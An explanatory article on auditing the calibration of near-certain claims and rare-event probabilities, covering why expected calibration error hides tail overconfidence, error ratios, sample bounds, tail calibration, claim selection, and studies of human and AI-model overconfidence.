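# Auditing the calibration of near-certain claims and rare-event probabilities

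## Near-certain claims and what it means for them to be calibrated

Calibration is how closely the confidence a person or an AI system has in its claims matches the share of those claims that are true. An audit tests this by checking a set of claims against the facts. Near-certain claims, those made with at least 99 percent confidence, are hard to audit because they include few false claims from which to estimate the error rate.

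Suppose an assistant assigns 99.9 percent confidence to each of 1,000 statements, and someone checks them all. One is false, which is the number expected if the assistant is calibrated. In a second batch of 1,000, five are false. No single error shows that the assistant is overconfident, because a calibrated assistant also makes some false statements at 99.9 percent. But if each statement independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, five or more errors would occur in only about four of every 1,000 batches. Overconfidence is therefore a better explanation than bad luck, though bad luck remains possible.

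The stated confidence is the probability that a claimant assigns to their claim being true, here 0.999. The stated error rate is one minus that, or 0.001. The actual error rate is the share of claims that are false, which is 0.001 in the first batch and 0.005 in the second. A set of claims is overconfident when its actual error rate is above the stated rate, and underconfident when it is below.

### One claim and many

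*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the definition that researchers still use. A judge is calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of true propositions among all those given a certain probability equals that probability. According to the paper, if someone gives a proposition a probability of .7 and it proves false, that alone does not invalidate the assessment. But if someone gives .7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 are true, something is wrong. Likewise, one false claim at 99 percent does not show that a judge is miscalibrated.

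Claims made with 100 percent confidence have a stated error rate of zero, so a single false one is enough to refute that rate. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to follow each answer with a whole number from 0 to 100, and told them that 100 meant absolute certainty. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4 percent of its answers and was right on 79 percent of those. Because the scale allowed only whole numbers, 100 could mean anything from 99.5 up, but rounding would explain an error rate of at most half a percent, far below the 21 percent observed.

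Calibration is also different from the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that a model could be calibrated by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, but this would not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model can also be poorly calibrated and still give higher probabilities to the claims that turn out true. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model's mean stated probability of resolving a conjecture was 0.617, and it resolved about a tenth of them, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the ones it resolved.

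Stated confidence can be poorly calibrated and also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of an on-device Apple language model, found a mean stated confidence of 98.8. The probability that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 0.47, no better than chance.

### Small steps near certainty

When stated confidence rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, the expected errors fall by 90 percent, from ten in 1,000 to one. The same increase of 0.9 percentage points from 50 percent reduces the expected errors by less than 2 percent, from 500 in 1,000 to 491.

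The difference is easier to see in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.

| Stated confidence | Stated error rate | Expected errors in a million claims | Odds that a claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 500,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 100,000 | 9 to 1 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 10,000 | 99 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 1,000 | 999 to 1 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 100 | 9,999 to 1 |
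| 99.999% | 0.00001 | 10 | 99,999 to 1 |

Raising a probability from 99 to 99.9 percent multiplies the odds by about ten, as does raising it from 50 to 91 percent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, new evidence multiplies the odds, so both changes require about equally strong evidence.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, make the same point about the accuracy of AI systems. Over a million queries, a model that is right 99.9 percent of the time fails 1,000 times, and one that is right 99.999 percent of the time fails 10 times. They also tested small models on many variants of a school arithmetic problem, taking the majority answer from 16 attempts. Two of the models were each right on more than 99.9 percent of the variants, but one failed 2.4 times as often as the other (0.0614 percent against 0.0254 percent).

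Giving an event a very low probability is equivalent to claiming with near certainty that it won't happen. An engineer who puts the chance of a valve failing this year at one in 1,000 is 99.9 percent confident that it will hold, and is wrong if it fails. If such valves fail at a rate of one in 200, the engineer is overconfident by a factor of five, as the assistant was on its second batch. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) note that the rare event matters most in many settings, including accidents and rare diseases. They write that the difference between probabilities of .01 and .001 is very hard to discern and may matter much more than the difference between .3 and .301.

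### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually sum up calibration in a single figure, the expected calibration error; *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes it as the measure that scientific publications commonly report. To compute it, one sorts the claims into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin one takes the share of claims that are true (the accuracy) and the mean stated confidence, and notes the gap between them without regard to sign. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of claims in it:

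ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of claims in bin b and N the number of all claims. The idea is older than the name. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips already listed a "mean absolute discrepancy score" of this form, which two other psychologists had published in 1961. Recent work generally cites *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), in which Chuan Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks were no longer well calibrated.

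The measure works in the middle of the scale. Khaitan and colleagues report a value of 0.513 for the 100 conjectures, which clearly indicates poor calibration.

A system that always states 99.9 percent confidence and is right 99 percent of the time has an expected calibration error of 0.009, because all its claims fall into one bin, where the gap is 0.999 minus 0.990. The six models that Dai and Wang tested scored between 0.08 and 0.17, so by this measure the system would look almost nine times better than the best of them. Yet it is wrong ten times as often as its stated confidence implies. The last column below gives the error ratio, which is the number of observed errors divided by the number of expected errors. The ratio is 1 for calibrated claims.

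| Stated confidence | Share true | Expected calibration error | Expected errors per 1,000 | Observed errors per 1,000 | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 400 | 500 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.05 | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.009 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.0099 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |

Between the last two rows, the overconfidence grows tenfold but the measure hardly changes. When 1 percent of the claims are false, the accuracy is only 0.01 below complete certainty, so an overconfident system's gap cannot exceed 0.01. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) prove a general version of this in *Beyond ECE*. For any set of N predictions with at least one error, confidences can be assigned so that the expected calibration error stays below 1/N while the overconfidence, measured as a ratio, exceeds any chosen limit. They conclude that a gap should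 be judged relative to the stated error rate, which is one minus the confidence. The next section uses this idea to define tail calibration formally.

This weakness matters in practice because engineers adjust systems to do well on the usual measures. Martin-Maroto and colleagues tested isotonic regression, a standard repair that resets each confidence according to the accuracy seen on separate data, on 15 data sets. Their ratio, which equals the error ratio when all claims carry the same confidence, averaged 1.12 before the repair and more than 326,000 after it, though a few extreme data sets drive that average. The ratio rises because the method sets the confidence to exactly 1 where the separate data contained no errors, which gives any error on new data a probability of zero.

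Binning can also hide miscalibration among near-certain claims, because ten equal bins group together everything from 90 to 100 percent. Suppose 500 claims are made at 92 percent, of which 495 are true, and 500 at 99.9 percent, of which 465 are true. The mean confidence is 0.9595 and the accuracy is 0.96, so the expected calibration error is only 0.0005. Underconfidence in the first group cancels overconfidence in the second, where 35 claims are false instead of the expected 0.5. Nixon and colleagues built a similar example in the middle of the scale, with 450 predictions at 0.52 that were all wrong and 550 at 0.58 that were all right, and found an expected calibration error of 0.003.

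*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that when most answers are right, a system that reports uniformly high confidence can have a deceptively low calibration error. In *Too Sure to Be Safe* (2026), a study of models that look for anomalies in computer logs, the usual measures often indicated moderate calibration, even though the models' confidence in their wrong predictions frequently exceeded 0.9. The paper attributes this to correct cases dominating the average. That explanation is right, but high confidence in errors does not by itself prove miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated system that makes every claim with 99.9 percent confidence will still be wrong about one time in 1,000, and it will have been 99.9 percent confident each time. Its calibration depends on how many of these errors it makes relative to the number of claims.

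A gap of 0.009 means nine extra errors in 1,000 claims. The expected calibration error treats this as small, which is reasonable if all errors are equally serious and the reader takes claims one at a time and would act the same way at 99 percent as at 99.9. The gap becomes important when people rely on the number itself, for instance to decide which claims need no second look, or when they chain claims together. An argument with 100 independent steps, each true with probability 0.999, holds in full about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent at 0.99 per step.

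### Samples, bounds, false alarms and power

So far the checker has looked at every claim. An auditor cannot do that for an assistant that makes a million claims a day, so the auditor checks a random sample in which every claim has the same chance of selection. If the auditor instead checked only claims that users complained about or that were easy to look up, nobody could tell how far the measured error rate was from the actual one.

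A random sample can differ from the whole by chance. If the actual error rate is one in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 claims has a 37 percent chance of containing no errors, a 37 percent chance of containing one, and a 26 percent chance of containing two or more. An auditor therefore reports a confidence bound along with the error count. The upper 95 percent bound is the highest error rate compatible with the sample, meaning that at any higher rate, a sample of the same size would have less than a 5 percent chance of containing no more errors than the auditor found.

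If the assistant's two batches are random samples of everything it states at 99.9 percent, the batch with one error puts an upper bound of about 0.47 percent on its error rate. The actual rate could therefore be almost five times the stated 0.1 percent, even though that batch looked perfectly calibrated. For the batch with five errors, the useful figure is the lower bound of about 0.2 percent, which is twice the stated rate. From that batch, the auditor can say with some assurance that the assistant's 99.9 percent is too high, though not by how much.

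Small samples leave wide bounds on an error rate. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, an audit of six AI models on financial documents, Sánchez (2026) checked by hand 25 answers that the grading program had marked correct and agreed with all 25. Sánchez notes that this result is still consistent with a rate of wrongly passed answers as high as roughly 13 percent.

An auditor who has to reach a verdict also needs a rule, and any rule can raise a false alarm or miss real overconfidence. Suppose the auditor decides in advance to report overconfidence if 1,000 claims made at 99.9 percent contain four or more errors. This rule will raise a false alarm in about 2 percent of samples from a perfectly calibrated assistant. The stated chance of a false alarm can itself be wrong when errors are few. Martin-Maroto and colleagues simulated perfectly calibrated predictions and applied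 a rule that should have raised a false alarm 0.13 percent of the time. With 100 predictions per data set, it did so in 7 of 1,000 trials, about five times too often, because the bell-curve approximation behind the rule fits small samples badly.

An audit can also miss overconfidence. Its power is the probability that it detects a miscalibration of a given size. Under the four-error rule, the auditor has a 99 percent chance of catching an assistant whose actual error rate is ten times the stated one, a 74 percent chance when the actual rate is five times the stated one, and only a 14 percent chance when it is double. Lowering the threshold to three errors would raise that last figure to 32 percent, but 8 percent of audits of a calibrated assistant would then give false alarms. The auditor has to check more claims to improve both figures at once.

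## Fixing what is tested and on which claims

Before checking any claim, an auditor should write down the choices that can decide the result, including which quantity to measure, what size of error matters and which claims the result will apply to. Someone who makes these choices after seeing the errors can often find one version of the audit that the claimant passes and another that the claimant fails.

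An audit of near-certain claims should measure the error ratio, which is the number of actual errors divided by the number expected, among claims at or above a confidence threshold such as 99 percent. The expected number is the sum of the claims' stated error rates. If 600 claims are stated with 99 percent confidence and 400 with 99.9 percent, the expected number is 600 × 0.01 + 400 × 0.001 = 6.4, so 16 false claims give a ratio of 2.5. The ratio varies by chance from one threshold to another. An auditor who tries 99, 99.5 and 99.9 percent and reports the worst result will too often conclude that calibrated claimants are overconfident.

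The size of error that matters depends on how people use the claims. A hospital that skips the second check on anything stated at 99.9 percent might accept twice the stated error rate but not ten times that rate. The auditor needs a limit like this to work out how many claims to check. Without one, almost any claimant will fail the audit if the sample is large enough, because hardly any claimant's actual error rate exactly equals the stated rate.

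### Three questions about one error rate

Suppose a claimant makes many claims at 99 percent. An auditor who reports that the error rate "is 1 percent" could be answering any of these questions:

- Is the actual error rate at most 1 percent? This suits a user who cares only about safety. An underconfident claimant passes.
- Is it equal to 1 percent? This is what calibration literally means. A sample can contradict exact equality but can never establish it.
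- Is it within a factor of two of 1 percent, that is, between 0.5 and 2 percent? To answer yes, the auditor needs a lower bound above 0.5 percent and an upper bound below 2 percent.

The same sample can give a different answer to each question. The table shows three possible results from 1,000 claims made with 99 percent confidence, where ten errors are expected.

| Errors found | Lower and upper 95 percent bounds | At most 1 percent? | Equal to 1 percent? | Within a factor of two? |
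|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08% and 0.77% | Yes | No, too few errors | Undecided |
| 10 | 0.54% and 1.69% | Undecided | Not contradicted | Yes |
| 20 | 1.3% and 2.9% | No | No, too many errors | Undecided |

To establish that the error rate is at most 1 percent, an auditor checking 1,000 claims would have to find four or fewer errors, even though a rate of exactly 1 percent would produce ten on average. Establishing that the rate is within a factor of two of 1 percent is also hard, because it requires 10, 11 or 12 errors, and a perfectly calibrated claimant produces one of those counts only about a third of the time. A test of whether the rate equals 1 percent is much easier to pass, especially in a small audit. One error in 100 claims would pass, but it is compatible with any rate from 0.05 to 4.7 percent, so finding no sign of miscalibration in a small sample is weak evidence of calibration.

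### Tail calibration

Statisticians who forecast quantities such as rainfall have a formal definition of calibration at the extremes. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, start from forecasts that give a whole probability distribution, where F(t) is the forecast probability of an amount no greater than t. They choose a high threshold t and make two comparisons. The first concerns how often the outcome passes the threshold:

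occurrence ratio = (number of outcomes above t) / Σ (1 − F(t))

The sum runs over all forecasts and gives the number of times they implied that the threshold would be passed. The second comparison concerns severity, meaning how far above the threshold the outcome lands. For each outcome y above t, one computes

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

which is the share of the forecast's probability above t that lies between t and the actual outcome. If the forecasts get the size of the excess right, the values of z spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they pile up near 1, the extremes are worse than forecast. A forecaster is tail calibrated if, as t rises towards the highest possible outcome, the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the values of z approach an even spread.

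Both conditions are necessary. A forecaster might describe perfectly how large floods are when they happen, but still put the chance of a flood ten times too low. Another might get the overall frequency of floods right but badly underestimate the large ones.

Ordinary calibration does not guarantee either. The usual check is whether the values of F(y), computed for every outcome, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One of Allen and colleagues' examples passes this check but fails in the tail. It can be restated with a river whose level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 metre above a mark. A forecaster tosses a coin each day and issues a uniform forecast, which runs from 1 metre below the mark to 1 metre above it after heads, and from 0 to 2 metres above it after tails. F(y) is then spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 after heads and between 0 and 0.5 after tails, so the two errors cancel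 and the overall spread is even. But the level exceeds 0.99 metres on 1 percent of days, while the forecast probability of this is 0.5 percent after heads and 50.5 percent after tails, or 25.5 percent on average, which gives an occurrence ratio of about 0.04.

Allen and colleagues found the same thing in 81,548 real one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. Two methods of correcting the raw forecasts did well on the ordinary check. One, which assumed a logistic distribution, was badly miscalibrated for heavy rain because its tails were too thin. Yet it scored about 1 percent better on a standard measure of accuracy than the other method, which was calibrated for heavy rain.

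True-or-false claims need a simpler version because a false claim has no excess to measure. Only the occurrence ratio remains, with the stated error rate replacing the forecast probability and the threshold applied to the stated confidence. This gives the error ratio. A claimant is tail calibrated if the error ratio stays close to 1 as the confidence threshold rises towards certainty. Exact calibration at every level would guarantee this, but real claimants are at best approximately calibrated, and near certainty a small calibration gap can still produce a large error ratio.

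### Selecting claims by confidence and never by outcome

The sum in the occurrence ratio includes the many occasions when nothing extreme happened, which people who judge forecasters after a disaster usually leave out. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to illustrate that if only the disasters count, a forecaster's best strategy is always to predict disaster.

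They showed this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. A "perfect" forecaster knew the average around which each outcome varied and used it as the prediction. An "extremist" knew the same average but added 2.5 to every prediction, a large bias when the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. Over all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over the largest 5 percent of outcomes, it was 2.12 for the perfect forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist, so the extremist appeared to be better.

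The effect is even clearer for rare-event probabilities. Suppose two engineers assess 10,000 valves, of which ten later fail. The first gives each valve a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the second gives each a 50 percent chance. A review of only the ten failures favours the second engineer, who gave them the higher probability. Over all the valves, the first engineer expected ten failures, which matches the actual number, while the second expected 5,000.

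Sorting by the forecast avoids the problem, because calibration concerns what happens after a given forecast. About one in 1,000 of the valves rated at 1 in 1,000 should fail, but calibration implies no comparable rate among the valves that failed. The method of review also affects what forecasters say. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes that forecasters who expect to be reviewed only after extreme events have a reason to exaggerate the chance of such events.

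The choice of questions can introduce selection by outcome into an audit unnoticed. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that news reports favour things that happened, so questions written from old news do too. Admitting only settled questions has a similar effect. In 2025, such a test set could include the question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 only because she had already died, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. An auditor should therefore list the claims before checking which are settled, and keep the unsettled ones on the list, marked as unsettled.

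### Defining the claim population

An error ratio applies only to the population of claims it was measured on. A usable definition of that population might specify the topic, period and confidence level, as in "every statement about drug doses that this version of the assistant made to users in October, in English, with a stated confidence of at least 99 percent". This definition also keeps the mix of easy and hard claims that users met, which is usually the mix they want to know about.

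A convenient set of questions can have a very different mix of topics. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting. More than half, 3,353, concern security and defence, and 3,220 of those come from a single database of armed conflicts. A good error ratio on that set would be weak evidence about claims in medicine.

Even when a test covers the right topics, average calibration can hide errors on particular kinds of question. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers questions about US state capitals and also supplies citations for theorems in functional analysis. The model could be underconfident about the capitals and overconfident about the citations, yet perfectly calibrated overall. Statisticians use the term "grouping loss" for the gap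 between a calibrated score and the actual probabilities for particular kinds of question, and *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies it to language models.

The auditor must also decide what counts as one claim. The sentence "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1970" is false as a single claim because the year is wrong. But it can also be split into four claims: that Collins was a pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was so in 1970. Only the last is false. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, found nested claims like these in the output of popular fact-checking programs, which split a text into subclaims and report the share that the evidence supports. They drop any subclaim that follows from another.

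The claim being tested should match whatever the confidence refers to. If an assistant gives 99 percent confidence to an answer as a whole, one false part makes the answer false. An auditor who instead applies the 99 percent to each of 20 independent parts would accept at least one error in about 18 percent of answers.

### Eliciting and rounding confidence

Auditors often have to ask for a numerical confidence for a claim, and the way they ask affects the result. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small language models with differently worded prompts and then asked for their confidence. With one wording, Mistral-7B gave a readable number in only 0.2 percent of its answers to a sentiment test, so dropping the unreadable answers would have left almost nothing to audit. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend asking in at least two ways, such as for a decimal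 and for a percentage, and reporting the share of readable replies for each combination of model, test and prompt.

The confidence scale must be fine enough to distinguish the levels being tested. On a scale of whole percentages, 99 covers everything from 98.5 to 99.5, so it could mean an error rate anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, and a claimant cannot express 99.9. The auditor can allow decimals or ask for the chance of being wrong as "one in how many". But a finer scale may not produce finer judgements. Dai and Wang found that models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values on a scale from 0 to 100, and that the three most common values made up at least 78 percent of each model's answers. Confidence given on a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better, but the top step of that scale covers everything above 97.5 percent, which is too coarse for near-certain claims.

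The fairest way to handle answers of "100 percent" is to report them separately and treat each as rounded from 99.5 percent or more. If 100 percent is taken literally, a single mistake makes the error ratio infinite. The rounded reading is more lenient, so a claimant who fails under it would also fail under the literal one.

Words such as "certainly" have no stated error rate. An auditor can measure how often claims containing the word are false and compare that with a limit set in advance, such as 1 percent. This checks whether the error rate is within the limit, but it does not test the claimant's calibration, because the auditor chose the limit. To test calibration, the auditor has to ask the claimant for a number, or publish a table that gives each word a number and have the claimant use it.

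Auditors of language models also choose whether to test the confidence a model states in words or numbers or the probability it computes internally for its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and state their confidence, and later had them choose between giving the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". In four models that answered without extended reasoning, stated confidence generally predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The internal probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. The response format also mattered. On one test, Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 more than 98 percent of the time when asked for a number, but its choices still varied on a ten-step scale of labels.

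Auditors should test the confidence that people will act on, which is usually the stated one. If they test internal probabilities, they should report how they computed them. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared the raw probability of an answer letter with the same probability rescaled so that the probabilities of the valid letters added up to 1. In the most extreme case, the expected calibration error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with rescaled ones, for the same model and questions.

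### Padding with easy claims

A claimant can pass an audit by mixing hard claims with easy ones. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims with 99 percent confidence. Of these, 900 are trivial and all true, and 100 are substantive, with nine false. The audit finds nine errors where ten were expected, an error ratio of 0.9. But the substantive claims contain all nine errors, where only one was expected. If those claims had a 1 percent error rate, nine or more errors would occur in fewer than one in a million samples of 100.

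*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) works out how far an expert can go in this direction. The expert knows the true probabilities and gains from what the listener does, like an analyst who earns a commission on certain shares. The listener trusts the expert as long as the forecasts pass a calibration test. The paper proves that in the long run the expert can merge strong and weak forecasts in any way that keeps the averages right. In its example, the chance of rain is 80 percent after a wet day and 20 percent after a dry one. A forecaster who blurs these into 60 and 40 percent still passes, but one who exaggerates them to 100 and 0 fails. The assistant's 900 claims with a true probability of 1 and 100 with a true probability of 0.91 average 0.991, so it can state 99 percent for all of them and still pass.

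Padding also happens without any intent to deceive. Paleka and colleagues describe a conclave in which one of 100 cardinals will become Pope. Someone who knows nothing about the cardinals can say of each, with 99 percent confidence, that he will not be chosen. Exactly one of the 100 claims will be false, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A better-informed observer who gives five front-runners 10 percent each and the others about 0.5 percent will look less well calibrated if one of the five wins, even though this observer's forecast is far more useful.

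The main remedy is to divide the claims into strata, such as trivial and substantive, and report an error ratio for each. The auditor must define the strata by features visible before grading. For example, "claims the assistant found hard" is not a valid stratum if the only sign of difficulty is that the assistant got them wrong. Detommaso and colleagues formed groups by clustering similar questions and by having a model answer yes-or-no questions about each one. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) acknowledges that a guarantee for each group is only as informative as the grouping.

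If an auditor divides claims into ten strata and holds each to the standard that would have applied to the whole, the audit needs about ten times as many claims. More comparisons also mean more false alarms. If ten independent tests each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging a calibrated claimant, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 percent. A stricter limit for each test lowers that chance but requires a still larger sample in each stratum. Detommaso and colleagues had the same difficulty with sample size when they adjusted confidence within groups, because some combinations of group and confidence level contained very few examples.

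A cheaper alternative is to keep one figure and weight each claim by the harm its falsehood would do:

weighted error ratio = Σ (weight × error) / Σ (weight × stated error rate)

where the error is 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one. With a weight of 1 for trivial claims and 10 for substantive ones, the padded audit gives 90 / (9 + 10), or about 4.7, in place of 0.9. This also costs precision, because a few heavy claims now dominate the result: the 1,000 claims estimate the ratio only about as precisely as 331 equally weighted ones would. The auditor has to fix the weights before grading, or they become another way to choose the result. Jiang and colleagues set theirs by informativeness, giving almost no weight to a statement that is obvious from the subject, such as that a footballer is a person. That works against padding, but an obvious statement can still be dangerous if it is false,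 so weights for an audit should reflect consequences as well.

### Passing without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can be calibrated in the long run, whatever happens. This seems to undermine calibration tests altogether. Their proof treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the events. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can win by sending rain whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and dry weather otherwise. But if the forecaster chooses at random, for example between 30 and 60 percent, and Nature must act without seeing the choice, the forecaster can adjust the odds of each choice based on past results so that stated and actual frequencies converge. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) lists several extensions of the calibration test that an ignorant forecaster can also pass.

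Passing a calibration test is therefore not evidence of expertise. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of weather that alternates between rain and sun. One forecaster says 100 percent before each rainy day and 0 before each dry one, and another says 50 percent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) splits a forecaster's average squared error into a calibration part and a refinement part, which measures how well the forecasts sort the events. The calibration part is zero for both forecasters, while the refinement part is zero for the first and 0.25 for the second.

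The theorem undermines an audit of near-certain claims less than it first appears to. It lets the forecaster choose which probabilities to state, and someone who has to predict fair coin tosses can stay calibrated only by saying about 50 percent. An ignorant forecaster cannot state 99 percent on hard questions and be right 99 percent of the time. If a claimant does achieve that on a well-defined population of claims, people can rely on the number for claims from that population, however the claimant arrived at it. A claimant who makes five times as many errors as the stated probabilities imply is still overconfident, whether or not an ignorant one could have passed the audit.

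The guarantee is also weak in the tail, because it concerns the difference between stated and actual frequencies, not the ratio of error rates. Finally, the ignorant forecaster needs to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. An auditor can prevent this by collecting all the claims, with their stated confidences, before revealing any grades.

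## Error rates found behind claims of near certainty

The number of claims an auditor has to check depends on how far the claimant's actual error rate is likely to be from the stated one. Suppose a claimant states 99.9 percent confidence but 15 percent of the claims are false. A random sample of 30 claims then has a 99 percent chance of containing an error, compared with 3 percent for a calibrated claimant. If the actual error rate is 0.2 percent, the auditor needs thousands of claims to distinguish it from the stated 0.1 percent.

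Past audits suggest that gross overconfidence is common. Quiz takers, forecasters and several leading AI models have all been wrong on roughly 10 to 30 percent of the claims they made with certainty or near certainty. Some AI models have been close to calibrated at around 95 percent confidence, but there is very little evidence about AI claims made at 99.9 percent.

### Odds of a million to one

In the classic study of people, *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein examined how often people are wrong when they are certain they are right. In the first of its four experiments, volunteers answered general-knowledge questions in one of several formats. Some filled in a blank, as in "Absinthe is a ...", and gave the probability that their answer was right. Others judged a single statement or chose between two answers. In every format, only about 70 to 85 percent of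 the answers given a probability of 1 were right.

The second experiment asked for odds, which have no upper limit, in case the probability scale leaves too little room near the top and someone who writes 1 only means 0.98. For each of 106 pairs of causes of death, such as homicide and suicide, 66 people each decided which one killed more people in the United States and gave the odds that their answer was right.

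These people may not have understood odds, so the researchers repeated the task with new participants, who first heard a lecture on probability, odds and calibration. The researchers also tried two-choice general-knowledge questions, because causes of death might be an unusually misleading topic. The table gives the share of right answers and the number of answers at each of three levels of odds.

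| Stated odds | Stated error rate | Causes of death | Causes of death, after lecture | General knowledge, after lecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100:1 | 1% | 73% of 1,180 | 87% of 319 | 80% of 376 |
| 1,000:1 | 0.1% | 81% of 862 | 84% of 219 | 88% of 334 |
| 1,000,000:1 | 0.0001% | 90% of 157 | 96% of 47 | 94% of 360 |

In the group without the lecture, about 320 of the 1,180 answers at 100:1 were wrong, when about 12 errors were expected, an error ratio of 27. At 1,000:1, people made about 160 errors when fewer than one was expected, a ratio of about 190. At a million to one, about 16 of the 157 answers were wrong, a ratio of about 100,000.

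People were right more often when they gave higher odds. But between 100:1 and 1,000,000:1, the error rate implied by their odds fell by a factor of 10,000, while the actual error rate fell only from 27 to 10 percent. An auditor who finds that a claimant is wrong 27 times as often as claimed at 99 percent confidence therefore can't assume that the same factor applies at 99.9 percent.

To test whether people meant the large odds they wrote down, the researchers offered participants a bet based on a bag of 100 white chips and two red ones, from which the odds of drawing a white chip are 50 to 1. The experimenter would draw one chip for every answer a participant had given odds of 50 to 1 or more. The participant would pay for each wrong answer and receive the same amount for each red chip, so someone with accurate odds could expect at least to break even. Most people accepted the bet, although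 they were wrong far more often than once in 51 answers and so stood to lose money.

These results are strong evidence of overconfidence, but the exact percentages may not apply to other claims. Everyone in a group answered the same questions, so one misleading pair could produce dozens of confident errors. The researchers also chose the questions, and people may be better calibrated about matters they deal with every day.

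### Forecasters with training and feedback

Quiz participants get little practice and rarely find out how well calibrated they are. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) studied people in a better position to learn. Over three years, 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions about world events for a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They could update their forecasts at any time and saw their scores as questions closed.

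Overall, the forecasters were well calibrated. Their average confidence in the outcome they thought most likely was 65.4 percent, and they were right 63.3 percent of the time. (The paper's abstract puts the overconfidence at 3 percent.) But calibration was worse at the top of the scale. Forecasts made with 95 percent confidence came true 90 percent of the time, an error ratio of 2. Forecasts made with complete certainty, which were 7.8 percent of the total, came true only 84 percent of the time, less often than those made with 95 percent confidence. Even if "certain" is read as 99.5 percent, the error ratio is 32.

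The most confident forecasts were especially unreliable soon after a question opened, when much could still change. An auditor should therefore record how long before the outcome each forecast was made.

An hour of training in probability reduced average overconfidence from 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points among people who worked alone, and from 2.8 to 0.7 points among those in teams. But in all four groups, trained and untrained, accuracy dropped when confidence was near 100 percent. A person can therefore be almost perfectly calibrated on average and still be badly overconfident when certain.

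Two features of the tournament limit what an auditor can conclude from the 84 percent figure. The agency left out questions whose outcomes it considered more than 90 or less than 10 percent likely, so forecasters had few easy chances to be rightly certain. Forecasters also declared certainty nearly 39,000 times, but on no more than 344 questions. If hundreds of people are certain of the same wrong outcome, their errors are evidence of only one surprise.

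Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, examined whether forecasters' finer distinctions carry any information. They rounded 764,448 forecasts from the same project to coarser scales, including ones based on the verbal categories that intelligence analysts use. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and this result did not depend on extreme probabilities.

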